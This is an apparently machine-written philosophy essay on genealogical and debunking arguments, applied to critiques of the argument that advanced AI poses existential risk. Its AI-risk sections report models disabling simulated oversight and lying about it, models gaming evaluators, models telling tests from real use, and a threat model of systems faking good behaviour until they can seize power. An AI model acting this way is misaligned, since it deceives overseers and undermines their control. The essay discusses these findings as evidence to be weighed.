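# Does an Idea's Origin Bear on Its Truth? Genealogical Arguments and the Critique of AI Safety

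## Two questions about a belief: where it came from and whether it is true

A genealogical argument draws a conclusion about a belief, concept or practice from an account of how people came to have it. Philosophers have made such arguments about religion, morality and the state, and some critics now make them about AI safety, the research field and movement that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence.

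An early example comes from Xenophanes of Colophon, a Greek poet and philosopher of the late sixth and early fifth centuries BCE. He remarked that Ethiopians give their gods snub noses and black skin, while Thracians give theirs blue eyes and red hair. He added that if horses and oxen had hands, they would draw gods that looked like themselves.

Most people who hear this feel that it undermines the Greek picture of the gods, though it is harder to say why. The gods might look like Greeks even if everything Xenophanes said about horses is true. In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan explains the problem as "alethic indifference" ("alethic" means concerning truth), which means that the belief comes from a cause we have no independent reason to expect will produce true beliefs on the subject. If people picture gods in their own likeness, they will do so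 whatever the gods look like, so a Thracian whose picture was accurate would have been lucky.

Xenophanes still believed in gods. He held that one god is greatest and resembles mortals in neither body nor thought. His remark about horses could not have supported that conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xenophanes* suggests that he relied on a separate assumption, that any divine being must be good or perfect, which rules out the thefts and adulteries in Homer. He also wrote that if someone happened to speak the truth about such matters, "still he himself would not know". A person can be right without having good grounds, and much of the trouble with genealogical arguments comes from confusing the two.

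### The genetic fallacy

That confusion is usually called the genetic fallacy. Srinivasan credits the term to the American philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, who used it in 1934 for two different mistakes. The first is to infer history from logic, by concluding that the logically simplest part of a thing must have come first in time. Cohen and Nagel had in mind the theorists who explained language, religion or government by what the "first" man must have done. The second is to offer an account of how a science, an art or an institution actually developed in place of an analysis of its structure. Srinivasan points out that the second mistake is a problem for people who use history to discredit an idea, while the first is a problem for many who use an origin story to justify one, as Hobbes and Locke did with the state.

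The meaning of "genetic fallacy" has since changed. Klement (2002) found in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that logic textbooks disagree about it: some count any judgement of a belief by its origin as fallacious, and others count only unfavourable ones. In his example, a politician backs a gun-control measure only because a study indicated that she would otherwise lose the election. It would be a mistake to infer that her position is wrong, and equally a mistake to infer that it was right if it had lost her money and votes. In the sense that matters for AI safety, the genetic fallacy is treating an idea's origin as proof that the idea is true or false.

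A belief's origin can still be evidence about its truth. If a person with good eyesight believes that the cat is on the mat because she is looking at it in daylight from six feet away, that is an excellent reason to think the belief true. Klement argues that it is much harder to infer from a belief's origin that the belief is false. Suppose a man got a belief from a magic eight-ball, the toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. The toy is right about half the time, so learning that he consulted it gives no evidence that the belief is false. It only removes the support he thought he had, and leaves us with what we would have believed without it. A bad origin is evidence of falsehood only if the process that produced the belief is wrong more often than right. Klement thinks such processes are rare, though he allows for the teenager determined to believe the opposite of whatever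 his parents believe.

### Discovery and justification

The standard defence against genealogical arguments comes from the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), he distinguished how a thinker finds a theorem from how he presents it to the public. He called these the context of discovery and the context of justification, and held that the theory of knowledge is concerned only with constructing the context of justification. For example, a mathematician who thinks of a result in the bath may leave that detail out of the published proof.

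People now mostly use "context of justification" for the question of whether a claim is justified. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, argues that Reichenbach meant something a little different. On her reading, the philosopher first writes a "rational reconstruction", an orderly version of the thinker's argument that the thinker would still accept as what they meant. The reconstruction may contain bad steps. Finding them is a separate job, which Reichenbach called the critical task and left outside the two contexts. The reconstruction is useful here because nobody can weigh a view's origins against the reasons for it until someone has written those reasons down.

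Historians disagree about what prompted Reichenbach to draw the distinction. Richardson, in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, accepts the reason given in the opening pages of the book, that Reichenbach wanted to separate the theory of knowledge from psychology. Howard, in *Lost Wanderers in the Forest of Knowledge*, thinks Reichenbach was arguing against Otto Neurath, an Austrian economist and philosopher. Neurath held that logic and experience leave scientists with a choice among theories, that they choose partly by social and political values, and that they should admit it. Srinivasan instead connects the distinction with the Nazis' rejection of theories of "Jewish origin". Reichenbach's biography is consistent with her reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Reichenbach*, the work of his circle was branded Jewish philosophy after Hitler came to power, and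 he lost his Berlin post and moved to Istanbul in 1933.

The three accounts are compatible, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Richardson can cite Reichenbach's own words. Howard grants that Reichenbach never names Neurath when he draws the distinction, and the link to Nazi persecution is inferred from Reichenbach's circumstances. If Reichenbach was right, his motives have no bearing on whether the distinction is a good one, and Srinivasan remarks that she has then wasted her audience's time by bringing them up.

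### Genealogies, defeaters and two kinds of evidence

In philosophy, a genealogy is an account of how a belief, concept or practice came about and why it persisted, intended to change how we regard it. Suppose a man believes it is dangerous to swim straight after lunch, and his aunt tells him that his grandmother invented the rule so that she could have a nap. This genealogy will probably weaken his belief in the rule. Other genealogies strengthen a belief, as when Srinivasan traces her belief that she is in a lecture hall to seeing the hall around her.

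Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justification, call information that weakens the case for a belief a defeater, and distinguish two kinds. In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, Maarten Boudry imagines a friend who claims that the CIA is tapping his phone. You then learn that he suffers from clinical delusions of persecution. This is an undercutting defeater because it removes the support his word gave the claim without showing that the claim is false. If an engineer took the phone and the line apart and found no tap, you would have a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the claim is false.

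A related distinction is between first-order evidence, which bears on a claim itself, and higher-order evidence, which bears on how well someone has judged the claim. Suppose a woman adds up a restaurant bill and gets 86 euros. The prices on the bill are first-order evidence about the total. Her companion's reminder that she has drunk four glasses of wine is higher-order evidence. The wine has no bearing on what the prices add up to, but she should be less sure of her answer until she has checked it.

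Facts about where a belief came from are nearly always higher-order evidence, and when they count against the belief, they nearly always do so by undercutting it. This helps with a dispute over Boudry's article. He argues that the label "genetic fallacy" is misleading, because only someone with very strong independent grounds for a belief can safely ignore its history. A reader replied that origins are irrelevant to truth whatever grounds one has. Both seem right, since the reader is talking about whether the belief is true and Boudry is talking about how confident anyone should be that it is.

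### The AI risk argument

The same questions can now be put to the claim that advanced AI is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People have defended this claim in many ways. The following version, the AI risk argument, has four premises:

1. People will probably build AI systems far more capable than themselves.
2. Nobody has a reliable method for making such systems pursue the goals their developers intend.
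3. Systems with unintended goals would tend to acquire resources and resist correction.
4. People might fail to stop them in time.

If all four premises hold, advanced AI could be catastrophic. Because the conclusion is about a risk, a defender does not need to be certain of any premise. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines a similar argument, adapted from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who states each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, so their probabilities can be multiplied. Someone who gives each of the four premises 80 per cent on those terms is committed to about 41 per cent for all of them together (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If she then learned something that cut her confidence in the third premise to 50 per cent, the total would fall to about 26 per cent. A genealogical critic who wants to lower her confidence therefore has to say which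 premise the origin story bears on and how much it should lower her confidence in that premise.

The argument also fairly represents what people say. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions about AI risk, records 14 chains of reasoning from 12 speakers that run from very capable systems with the wrong goals, through self-preservation and the gathering of resources, to the displacement or extinction of humanity. Published versions emphasise different steps. Cotra (2022), whose threat model is among those reviewed in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), focuses on training, arguing that present methods would by default produce systems that might fake good behaviour until they could seize power.

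There is first-order evidence of varying strength for each premise, much of it in the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). On the first premise, the report finds that the length of task AI agents can carry out on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On the second, it calls alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, "an open scientific problem", and describes two ways it can fail. One is that a developer may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, human feedback made systems better at convincing their evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at answering correctly. The other is that a system may learn the wrong behaviour even when the reward is correct. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent went to the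 old spot.

The third premise rests more on theory. Resources and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so, the argument goes, systems with very different goals would seek them. There is also some laboratory evidence. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done, although a simulated test with that instruction is quite different from a system doing so unprompted in the world. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* challenges the theory itself, arguing that the usefulness of power does not imply that a person would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it.

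On the fourth premise, Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release, and that companies may face pressure to cut back on safeguards. In February 2026, they also judged the evidence insufficient to determine whether present behaviour would scale up into a loss of control. So people can reasonably disagree about the argument without mentioning its history.

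### What an origin might discredit

Critics who argue from origins allege that concern about existential risk from AI descends from eugenics and transhumanism, the movement to transcend human limits through technology. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace this lineage through seven movements, which they group under the acronym TESCREAL. Critics also allege that a small network of funders built the field of AI safety, and that technology companies profit from portrayals of their products as nearly omnipotent.

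If all of this is true, it might discredit any of three things, and critics do not always make clear which they mean.

The most ambitious genealogical argument tries to show that the belief is false. Klement's point about the eight-ball applies here, so the critic would have to show that people with this ancestry or these funders are wrong about such matters more often than they are right. Showing only that their views were formed without regard to the evidence would not change how well the evidence supports the four premises.

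A more promising target is a person's justification for holding the belief, which can differ between two people who believe the same thing. One may have worked through the premises and experiments, while the other trusted friends who all read the same few authors. News about the funders gives the second person more reason for concern. Evidence in the argument's favour should be treated the same way. More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, guided the report by Bengio and colleagues, and its industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Someone who counts the experts as a reason for trust should also consider the companies a possible reason for caution. Both facts are higher-order evidence, and neither bears directly on whether a system with the wrong goals would resist correction.

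The remaining target is whether the question is worth asking. Srinivasan argues that some genealogies are valuable because they reveal the effects our beliefs and concepts have in the world, whether or not those beliefs are justified. A critic of AI safety might grant all four premises and still object that a few wealthy donors have led talented people to devote their careers to this question instead of to the harms AI is already doing. Since the critic has granted the premises, a defender would have to answer by showing that the question deserves the attention it gets.

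## How learning where a belief came from can remove the support for it

To use a belief's history against the person who holds it, a critic has to get from a claim about causes to a claim about justification. Philosophers call an argument that tries to do this a debunking argument. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the standard form:

1. *Causal premise.* Some process explains why a person believes a claim.
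2. *Linking premise.* That process does not track the truth of the claim.
3. *Conclusion.* The person's belief is unjustified.

The man with the magic eight-ball fits this form because the toy explains his belief but has no connection with whether it is true. Kahane points out that debunking can work against both sides of a dispute, since another eight-ball may explain why someone else believes the opposite.

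Kahane concludes that the causal premise requires a cause that rules out any influence that would track the truth. Showing that a suspect cause played some part in a belief is not enough. Some writers have suggested that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease played a part, it might only have drawn his attention to something he had independent reason to believe, or he might have started with the belief and found good reasons for it later. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, and this does nothing to discredit relativity.

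Most of the philosophical dispute is about the linking premise. Everyone agrees that a belief is undermined if it comes from a defective process. Egeland (2022) objects in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* that this is uninformative without an account of what makes a process defective.

### What makes an origin a bad one

The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines two pills. One makes people believe that Napoleon won at Waterloo, and the other that he lost. You believe that he lost, and then you discover that someone once slipped you the "Napoleon lost" pill. Joyce thinks this should undermine your faith in the belief, and most people agree.

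It is less obvious why learning about the pill should undermine your belief that Napoleon lost. The problem may be that the battle had no part in producing the belief, that someone could easily have slipped you a pill that made you believe he won, or that you would have believed he lost even if he had won. Philosophers have developed each of these ideas into a general version of the linking premise.

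Explanationists think that learning where a belief came from can remove its support by revealing that the belief has no explanatory connection to the facts. Korman and Locke (2021), in *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*, describe a woman who reads in a book that there are monarch butterflies in Namibia, then learns that its author had no contact with the country, even second-hand, and made everything up. Even if Namibia has monarchs, that fact does not explain why she believes it.

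But it would be too strict to give up every belief that the fact in question does not help to explain. Tomorrow's sunrise does not explain why anyone expects it. Egeland borrows another example from the philosopher Shaun Nichols. The chemist Lavoisier believed the caloric theory of heat, which is false, so its truth cannot explain his belief, but he was still justified if he had good evidence. Explanationists have therefore loosened the requirement in several ways. Some ask only that facts on the same subject explain the belief, as past sunrises explain our expectation of the next one. Korman and Locke argue for a version that requires the facts that explain the belief to also support it.

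Other philosophers think safety is what matters. *Modal Security* (Clarke-Doane and Baras 2019) defines a belief as safe if the person could not easily have reached a false answer to that question, or to a similar enough one, by the same method. The definition includes similar questions because a bad method can give a right answer by luck. For example, someone's faulty rules for working out tips might give the right answer for 20 per cent of $9.98 but the wrong answer for other bills.

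Safety explains why a pill that unpredictably produces either of two opposite beliefs would be a problem. It does less well with a case from Korman and Locke. Fred believes Fermat's Last Theorem because he remembers a mathematician telling him that someone had proved it. He then learns that his informant was really one of Fermat's descendants. They know of no proof, but they tell everyone they can that there is one, and they always reach the people they target. Fred should give up the belief. But a mathematical truth could not easily have been false, and the descendants would have reached him anyway, so as far as he can tell, he could not easily have been wrong. Clarke-Doane and Baras can reply that Fred's method was trusting people with ulterior motives, which often leads to error. But they acknowledge that there is no settled way to decide which description of a method is right.

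There are also justified beliefs that are unsafe. In Egeland's example, a girl asks her mother where babies come from. The mother had planned to say that storks bring them, but to her own surprise she tells the truth. The girl could easily have ended up with a false belief, but she seems perfectly justified in the one she has.

The remaining candidate is sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person, using the same method, would not have held it had it been false. The philosopher Robert Nozick used an example to explain why the method must be the same. A grandmother sees that her grandson looks well. If he had been ill, his parents would have kept him away and told her he was fine, and she would have believed them. But she would then have relied on their word, so this does not make her a bad judge of his health when she can see him.

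A belief that someone was bound to hold whatever the facts seems defective because it is insensitive to whether it is true. But Egeland, following the philosopher Roger White, argues that justified beliefs can be insensitive too. A jury with fingerprints, eyewitnesses and a DNA match is justified in rejecting a far-fetched theory that someone planted all the evidence. Yet if someone had planted it, the jury would have seen the same evidence and still rejected the theory.

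In simple cases, the three tests agree. Bourget and Mendelovici (2023), in *Debunking Debunking*, describe Carlos, who concludes that Bob is a good student because Bob got an A in Alice's class. Carlos then learns that Alice gives everyone an A. His belief fails all three tests, because Bob's ability did not help to explain it, Carlos would have held it even if Bob were a bad student, and he could easily go wrong about Bob's classmates by the same method.

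Their example of the Gala apples is harder. When Gabby was a child, before she had heard of Gala apples, a random cosmic event gave her the belief that ripe ones are red. No later experience could strengthen or weaken it. She grew up, saw many ripe red Gala apples, and then learned about the cosmic event. The colour of the apples does not explain her belief, so explanationism implies that she should now give it up. Her belief is also insensitive, because she would have held it even if the apples had been green. But she has seen that the apples are red, and Bourget and Mendelovici are surely right that her belief is in good standing.

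These tests go wrong because they are based on what caused the belief, whereas Gabby's support comes from what she has seen. McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, makes a related point about the chemist August Kekulé, who is supposed to have thought of benzene's ring shape after dreaming of a snake eating its own tail. The dream does not undercut his belief, because his evidence came from later experiments. McBrayer argues that an origin story can undercut a belief only if it traces the belief back to the person's evidence.

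This also explains the Waterloo case. Once you learn that the pill produced your apparent memory of Napoleon's defeat, that memory is no longer a reason to believe he lost. You still have a reason if you have since read a good history of the battle.

### Debunking as a change in probability

Bourget and Mendelovici therefore apply debunking to justifications and use probabilities to say when it happens. Let P be the claim and J the justification for it. You debunk J when you learn that J is no more likely to be true if P is true than if P is false. In symbols, you learn that p(J|P) ≤ p(J|not-P), where p(J|P) is the probability of J given P. In other words, you learn that J is not evidence for P.

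For Carlos, P is that Bob is a good student and J is that Bob got an A from Alice. Bayes' theorem gives the confidence he should have in P once he knows J:

p(P|J) = p(J|P) × p(P) / [p(J|P) × p(P) + p(J|not-P) × p(not-P)]

Suppose he is undecided before he hears about the grade, so his prior, p(P), is 0.5. If he thinks Alice gives an A to 80 per cent of good students and 20 per cent of the others, his confidence after hearing about the grade should be 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8. The table shows what happens if he then learns that Alice marks differently from how he thought.

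| Alice's marking | Chance of an A if Bob is good | Chance of an A if he is not | Carlos's confidence that Bob is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| As he first believed | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Unrelated to ability | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Weakly related to ability | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Upside down | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If Alice's marks have nothing to do with ability, Carlos's confidence goes back to 0.5. The same happens if everyone gets an A, since an A is then certain whatever the person's ability. If her marks are weakly related to ability, he keeps part of his confidence. Bourget and Mendelovici think that justification comes in degrees, and that a discovery debunks a justification to exactly the degree that it shows the evidence to be weaker than it seemed.

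In the last row, Carlos has a reason to think that Bob is a bad student. His source is the rare kind that Klement allowed for, one that is wrong more often than right. McBrayer's example is a fuel gauge wrongly installed so that it reads full when the tank is empty.

By the same arithmetic, a debunker weakens the support for a belief much more by showing that someone would have accepted it even if it were false than by showing that she might never have come across it. Yeo, in *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, considers someone who has a moral intuition and thinks she would have it with probability 0.9 if the moral claim were true and 0.1 if it were false. If her prior is 0.5, the intuition raises her confidence to 0.9. If she then learns that she might easily not have had the intuition even though the claim is true, and lowers the 0.9 to 0.5, her confidence falls only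 to 0.83. If she learns instead that she would quite probably have had it even if the claim were false, and raises the 0.1 to 0.5, her confidence falls to 0.64.

Yeo also notes that debunking affects only people who had given the evidence too much weight. For example, someone who already assumed that Alice was a careless marker has nothing to revise.

Debunking therefore returns a person to her prior, as with the eight-ball, rather than refuting the claim. That prior need not be 0.5. *Why They Disagree* reconstructs the reasoning of the investor Marc Andreessen, who regards the claim that AI could destroy humanity as extraordinary and demands extraordinary proof. In these terms, he has a low prior. Suppose his is 0.05 and someone else's is 0.5, and they both discover that a study they had relied on is worthless. They go back to 0.05 and 0.5, and still have to argue about whose prior was right.

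Debunking also affects only one justification at a time. Suppose Carlos has two independent reasons for thinking Bob is good, each as strong as the A first seemed to be. Together they raise his credence from 0.5 to about 0.94, and if he loses one of them, it falls only to 0.8.

A dispute over surveys of AI researchers shows how this works. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the organisation AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and half of them put the probability at 5 per cent or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part, arguing that the framing of the questions promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. If that framing would have drawn similar answers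 however small the risk, the survey is weak evidence, and anyone who relied on it should be less confident that the risk is serious. This would not weaken the evidence from experiments in which AI systems learned the wrong goals.

### Evolution and morality

The most developed use of debunking is in moral philosophy. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Street starts from the premise that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. She asks moral realists, who hold that some moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks, how those truths are related to selection. If there is no relation, evolution has shaped our judgements without regard to the truth, which Street compares to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the course. If realists answer that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths, she replies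 that biology has a better explanation, which is that certain attitudes helped our ancestors survive and reproduce whether or not they were correct.

Joyce goes further, arguing that our moral beliefs come from a process that has nothing to do with their truth, and that we should be agnostic about them unless we find other support.

The best-known answer is the third-factor reply, which looks for something connected to both evolution and morality. David Enoch suggests survival. He argues that selection tends to produce beliefs that help us survive, and survival is generally good, so our moral beliefs tend to be roughly right even though moral truths did not cause them. Erik Wielenberg points out that any creature able to form beliefs about rights must have sophisticated mental faculties, and argues that a creature with such faculties has rights.

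Yeo explains that Carlos goes back to his prior because learning how Alice marks does not, by itself, give him any information about Bob. Defenders of the third-factor reply deny that the evolutionary story is neutral in this way. They argue that if survival is good, learning that a moral belief helped our ancestors survive makes the belief more likely to be true. Yeo adds that this connection may be weak, and that defenders need to show it is strong enough to support people's confidence in their moral beliefs.

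The obvious objection to the third-factor reply is that "survival is good" is itself one of the moral beliefs in dispute. Sinclair (2018), in *Belief pills and the possibility of moral epistemology*, thinks that the argument depends on what we may assume about moral truth, and that some such assumptions are reasonable. Bakka (2023), in *Debunking Debunked?*, concludes that the third-factor reply, properly understood, does not help, but also that current debunking arguments fail to show that no moral belief is justified.

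Other replies do not appeal to survival. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* challenges the causal premise. If people sometimes hold a moral belief because they recognised a good reason for it, an explanation that mentions only evolution and psychology is incomplete, just as it would be for a competent mathematician's mathematical beliefs. Clarke-Doane and Baras suggest that evidence can undercut a belief only if it gives us reason to doubt that the belief is safe or sensitive. Basic moral truths, if there are any, could not have been otherwise. If evolution also made it hard for us to believe anything else, then we could not easily have been wrong, and the evolutionary explanation gives us no reason to think our moral beliefs unsafe. Fred could not easily have been wrong about Fermat's Last Theorem either, so anyone who thinks he should give up his belief has a reason to be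 suspicious of this argument.

Moral beliefs are unusually vulnerable to debunking because many of them rest on intuition. Someone asked why pain is bad, for example, may have no further reason to give. Kahane argues that once a debunker discredits such an intuition, we would not normally have any reason to look for another justification.

### Debunking the four premises

The AI risk argument rests partly on intuition and partly on measurements and experiments, so a debunker has to address several kinds of justification. Pointing out that no superhuman AI has caused anyone to believe in superhuman AI would not be enough, because no forecast, including the forecast that AI will be harmless, is caused by the future it predicts.

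Evidence could count against the premises of the argument for existential risk from AI, so a debunker has to take them separately. Andreessen complains that claims about existential risk are unfalsifiable. If he were right, we would expect to see the same things whether or not AI was dangerous, so nothing we have seen would be evidence of danger, and all the claims would be debunked at once. But if AI progress stopped for a decade, that would count against the claim that people will probably build systems far more capable than themselves, and a dependable way of giving AI systems the goals we intend would refute the claim that nobody has one.

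**People will probably build AI systems far more capable than themselves.** Some people believe this because the heads of AI companies say so, and here the debunker has a good case. A company that sells AI has a motive to exaggerate what it can do, so its executives might well make the same predictions even if progress were about to stall. Anyone relying only on their word should return to the view she held before hearing it. Measurements showing that AI agents can complete increasingly long tasks are harder to dismiss. The debunker would have to show that the trend would look much the same if the systems were not improving, for instance because testers had dropped the tasks that newer systems failed.

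**Nobody has a reliable method for making such systems pursue the goals their developers intend.** Part of the evidence is that no one has produced such a method. This evidence is fairly sensitive to the truth, because a company that had one would have good reason to advertise it. The rest of the evidence comes from experiments in which training went wrong. Funders who want to hear about failures cannot make an agent pursue the wrong goal, but they can affect which experiments people run and publish. The debunker would therefore need to find unreported successes, or show that researchers would find failures like these even if a reliable method existed.

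The most promising target for a debunker is the premise that systems with unintended goals would tend to acquire resources and resist correction, since many people accept it because a short theoretical argument strikes them as right. The debunker would have to show that the argument would strike them that way even if it were wrong, perhaps because they grew up on stories about rebellious machines or heard it only from people who already agreed. Sempere (2023) raises a worry of this kind in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. He thinks there are selection effects in which arguments people discover and pass on, so the number of arguments on one side may partly reflect how many people were looking for them. He still considers the risk important, and uses the point to argue against near-certainty of catastrophe. Selection effects undercut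 a belief based on having heard many more arguments for the risk than against it, but a person who has followed one of the arguments and found no mistake has a different justification.

A simpler objection to the laboratory evidence for this premise is that researchers had told the models to achieve a goal at all costs. This objection undercuts the evidence without mentioning who the researchers were or what they believed, which fits Bourget and Mendelovici's view that there is no special principle for debunking people's beliefs. Facts about people matter only if they bear on how good the evidence is.

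**People might fail to stop them in time.** The claim is only that people might fail, so modest evidence is enough to support it, and debunking one reason for it will usually leave others. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) analyses a shorter argument for existential risk. In replying to critics, Cappelen and colleagues say it is not clear that people could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves. A debunker would have to show that they would have this doubt even if deterrence would work, which seems difficult when the doubt rests on the difference in power. Origin stories can also undercut the opposite view. A company has a motive to assure the public that it can always switch its systems off, and it would probably give that assurance even if it could not.

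Suppose a debunker removed every reason someone had for believing each of the four premises. If she went back to even odds on each, supposing the earlier ones true, she would still put the probability of all four at about 6 per cent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), which is large for a catastrophe. It would be a mistake to take that figure seriously, because it depends on how many premises the argument has. Even odds on each premise of Cappelen and colleagues' argument would give 25 per cent, only because that argument has two premises instead of four. She would need a better reason for her priors than not knowing, and she would have to look for it in the evidence about AI.

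## Whether it matters that you would have believed otherwise elsewhere

People can be unsettled to notice that they would have believed something else if they had grown up or studied elsewhere, even if they know of nothing wrong with the process that produced their belief. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill remarked that most people trust the opinions of the part of the world they have contact with, such as their party, church or class. It never troubles such a person, Mill wrote, that the same causes that made him an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist or Confucian in Peking.

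The thought that he would have believed otherwise elsewhere troubled the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who grew up in a communist home in Montreal and kept the egalitarian views he learned there. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, one of the Gifford Lectures, he imagines identical twins who grow up apart, one as a devout Presbyterian and the other as a devout Catholic. When they meet, neither has an argument that the other has not heard and learned to answer. Then each realises that if they had swapped homes, they would almost certainly have swapped religions. Cohen thinks this should make it harder for them to keep their convictions. He thinks it should also trouble people who have no twin, since a plausible story about an imaginary one is just as challenging.

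Cohen's own example is his belief in the distinction between analytic truths, which are true by virtue of the meanings of words ("All bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which are true for some more substantial reason. In 1961 he could have done graduate work in philosophy at Harvard or Oxford, and he chose Oxford because Europe seemed more exciting than Massachusetts. Philosophers at Oxford relied on the distinction, while Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. Quine, had argued that there are no analytic truths. Cohen studied Quine's arguments closely and decided that they were not good. But he noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected the distinction, while those who had studied at Oxford mostly accepted it, although both groups knew the same arguments. He could not believe that this was a coincidence. In some sense he believed in the distinction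 because he had studied at Oxford, which is no reason to think the distinction sound.

Cohen does not think that every belief we owe to our upbringing is in trouble. Someone who learned as a child that the earth is round would have thought it flat if he had grown up among flat-earthers, but he can reasonably say that his grounds are overwhelming. Cohen could not say this about Oxford and Harvard. His argument is roughly as follows:

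1. It is irrational to believe one thing rather than a rival when you know you lack good reason to prefer it.
2. You lack good reason to prefer it if you cannot justifiably think that your grounds are better than the other side's.
3. Many people can see that they hold one belief rather than its rival because of their upbringing, and not because they have better grounds.

It follows that a great many religious, political and philosophical beliefs are irrational. Cohen found this hard to accept, but he could not easily find a mistake in the argument.

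### Ways of dismissing the worry

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that discoveries of this kind give nobody a reason to change their mind. He imagined a rich man who thinks justice requires higher taxes, and who then learns that unconscious self-interest produces everyone's moral convictions, including his view on taxes. The man still has the reasons that convinced him, and none of them was about his psychology. Dworkin thought the man could consider himself lucky that self-interest had led him to the right view. By the same reasoning, Cohen could check that the arguments for the distinction were good and be glad he went to Oxford.

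*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) describes an experiment that makes this response look bad. You watch a short video, then read some data on whether pet therapy helps chronically ill elderly patients. You find the data compelling and buy your grandmother a dog. The experimenters then tell you that half the subjects saw a video with subliminal cues, and that everyone who saw the cues came away convinced. They can't tell you which video you saw. It would be absurd to reply that since pet therapy works and you believe it works, you must have been lucky enough to see the ordinary video.

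Dworkin accepted consequences of this sort. But he was defending moral convictions, which he thought were special because they make no causal claims. He agreed that astrology, which makes such claims, has to pass causal tests. The AI risk argument is mostly about what AI systems and the people who build them will do, so its defenders would get little help from Dworkin even if he was right about morality.

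Permissivists hold that a body of evidence sometimes allows more than one rational conclusion. Palaeontologists who have read the same papers disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, for example, and it seems harsh to call all but one group of them irrational. If the arguments about the analytic/synthetic distinction allow either view, Cohen's belief is rational, and the belief he would have formed at Harvard would have been rational too.

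Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, gives the most careful version of this reply. She asks whether someone who learns that she may have taken a drug that ruins people's reasoning about logic problems should worry that her answer is irrational or that it is false. Usually both worries apply, but in a permissive case, where more than one belief is rational, the second can apply without the first. Someone from a religious community who learns that she would otherwise have been an atheist can still be confident that her belief is rational, if either belief would have been. But once she sets aside her own reasoning about God, she has no grounds for thinking that her belief is true.

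Schoenfield argues that only the worry about irrationality should count. She imagines a perfectly rational man who thinks about God alone in a cave, free from any community's influence, and concludes that God exists. He knows that someone could rationally have reached the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. If he sets aside his own reasoning, he too has no grounds for expecting to have picked the true answer. So a rule that required people to give up beliefs for this reason would require him to give up his, and the same evidence could never rationally permit opposite conclusions. Permissivists think it sometimes can, so they have to reject the rule.

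This argument has no force for someone who doubts that permissive cases exist. Even if they do, Vavova points out, people can violate their own standards, and learning about an influence can be evidence that they have. Schoenfield agrees, and thinks Cohen may be an example. Beliefs from early childhood have usually shaped the rest of what a person thinks, so they are unlikely to conflict with it. Cohen, by contrast, was already an adult with standards of reasoning when he arrived at Oxford. Those standards may have favoured one answer about the distinction, and Oxford may have led him to the other.

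Permissivism is also of limited use to someone who has to act on a belief. A person deciding whether to spend her career on AI risk wants to know whether the danger is real, and it does not help her much to hear that she would have been equally rational to think it was not.

Roger White suspects that the worry is really about disagreement. We already know that it can be unsettling when intelligent people reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and perhaps Cohen has just found a vivid case of this. White considers a version in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that if it had any, they would reject the distinction. He grants that this would still undermine Cohen's belief. He thinks this is because able philosophers make strong cases for their opinions even when those opinions are false, which brings us back to the fact that able philosophers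 disagree.

Vavova replies that there is always someone who might have disagreed, so merely possible disagreement cannot explain why some influences are worrying and others are not. An influence can also be worrying when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone the same way, people who found out would still have reason to doubt their beliefs. She thinks that disagreement and suspicious influences are both evidence of error, though often of different errors. When two people get different answers to a sum, one of them has probably just made a slip. An influence such as indoctrination suggests a more systematic error in someone's thinking.

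### When an influence is evidence of a mistake

Vavova's own principle is that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about it. The reason must be independent of the belief and of the arguments and evidence for it. By "mistaken" she means having a false belief or being irrational, unreliable, overconfident or inconsistent.

The pet therapy experiment shows how the principle works. The experimenter might have been exposed to hidden cues at some point, just as she might be adopted without knowing it, but she has no particular reason to think so. The subject has learned that there is an even chance of having been primed, and so can't say "How lucky that I wasn't primed!" as the experimenter can.

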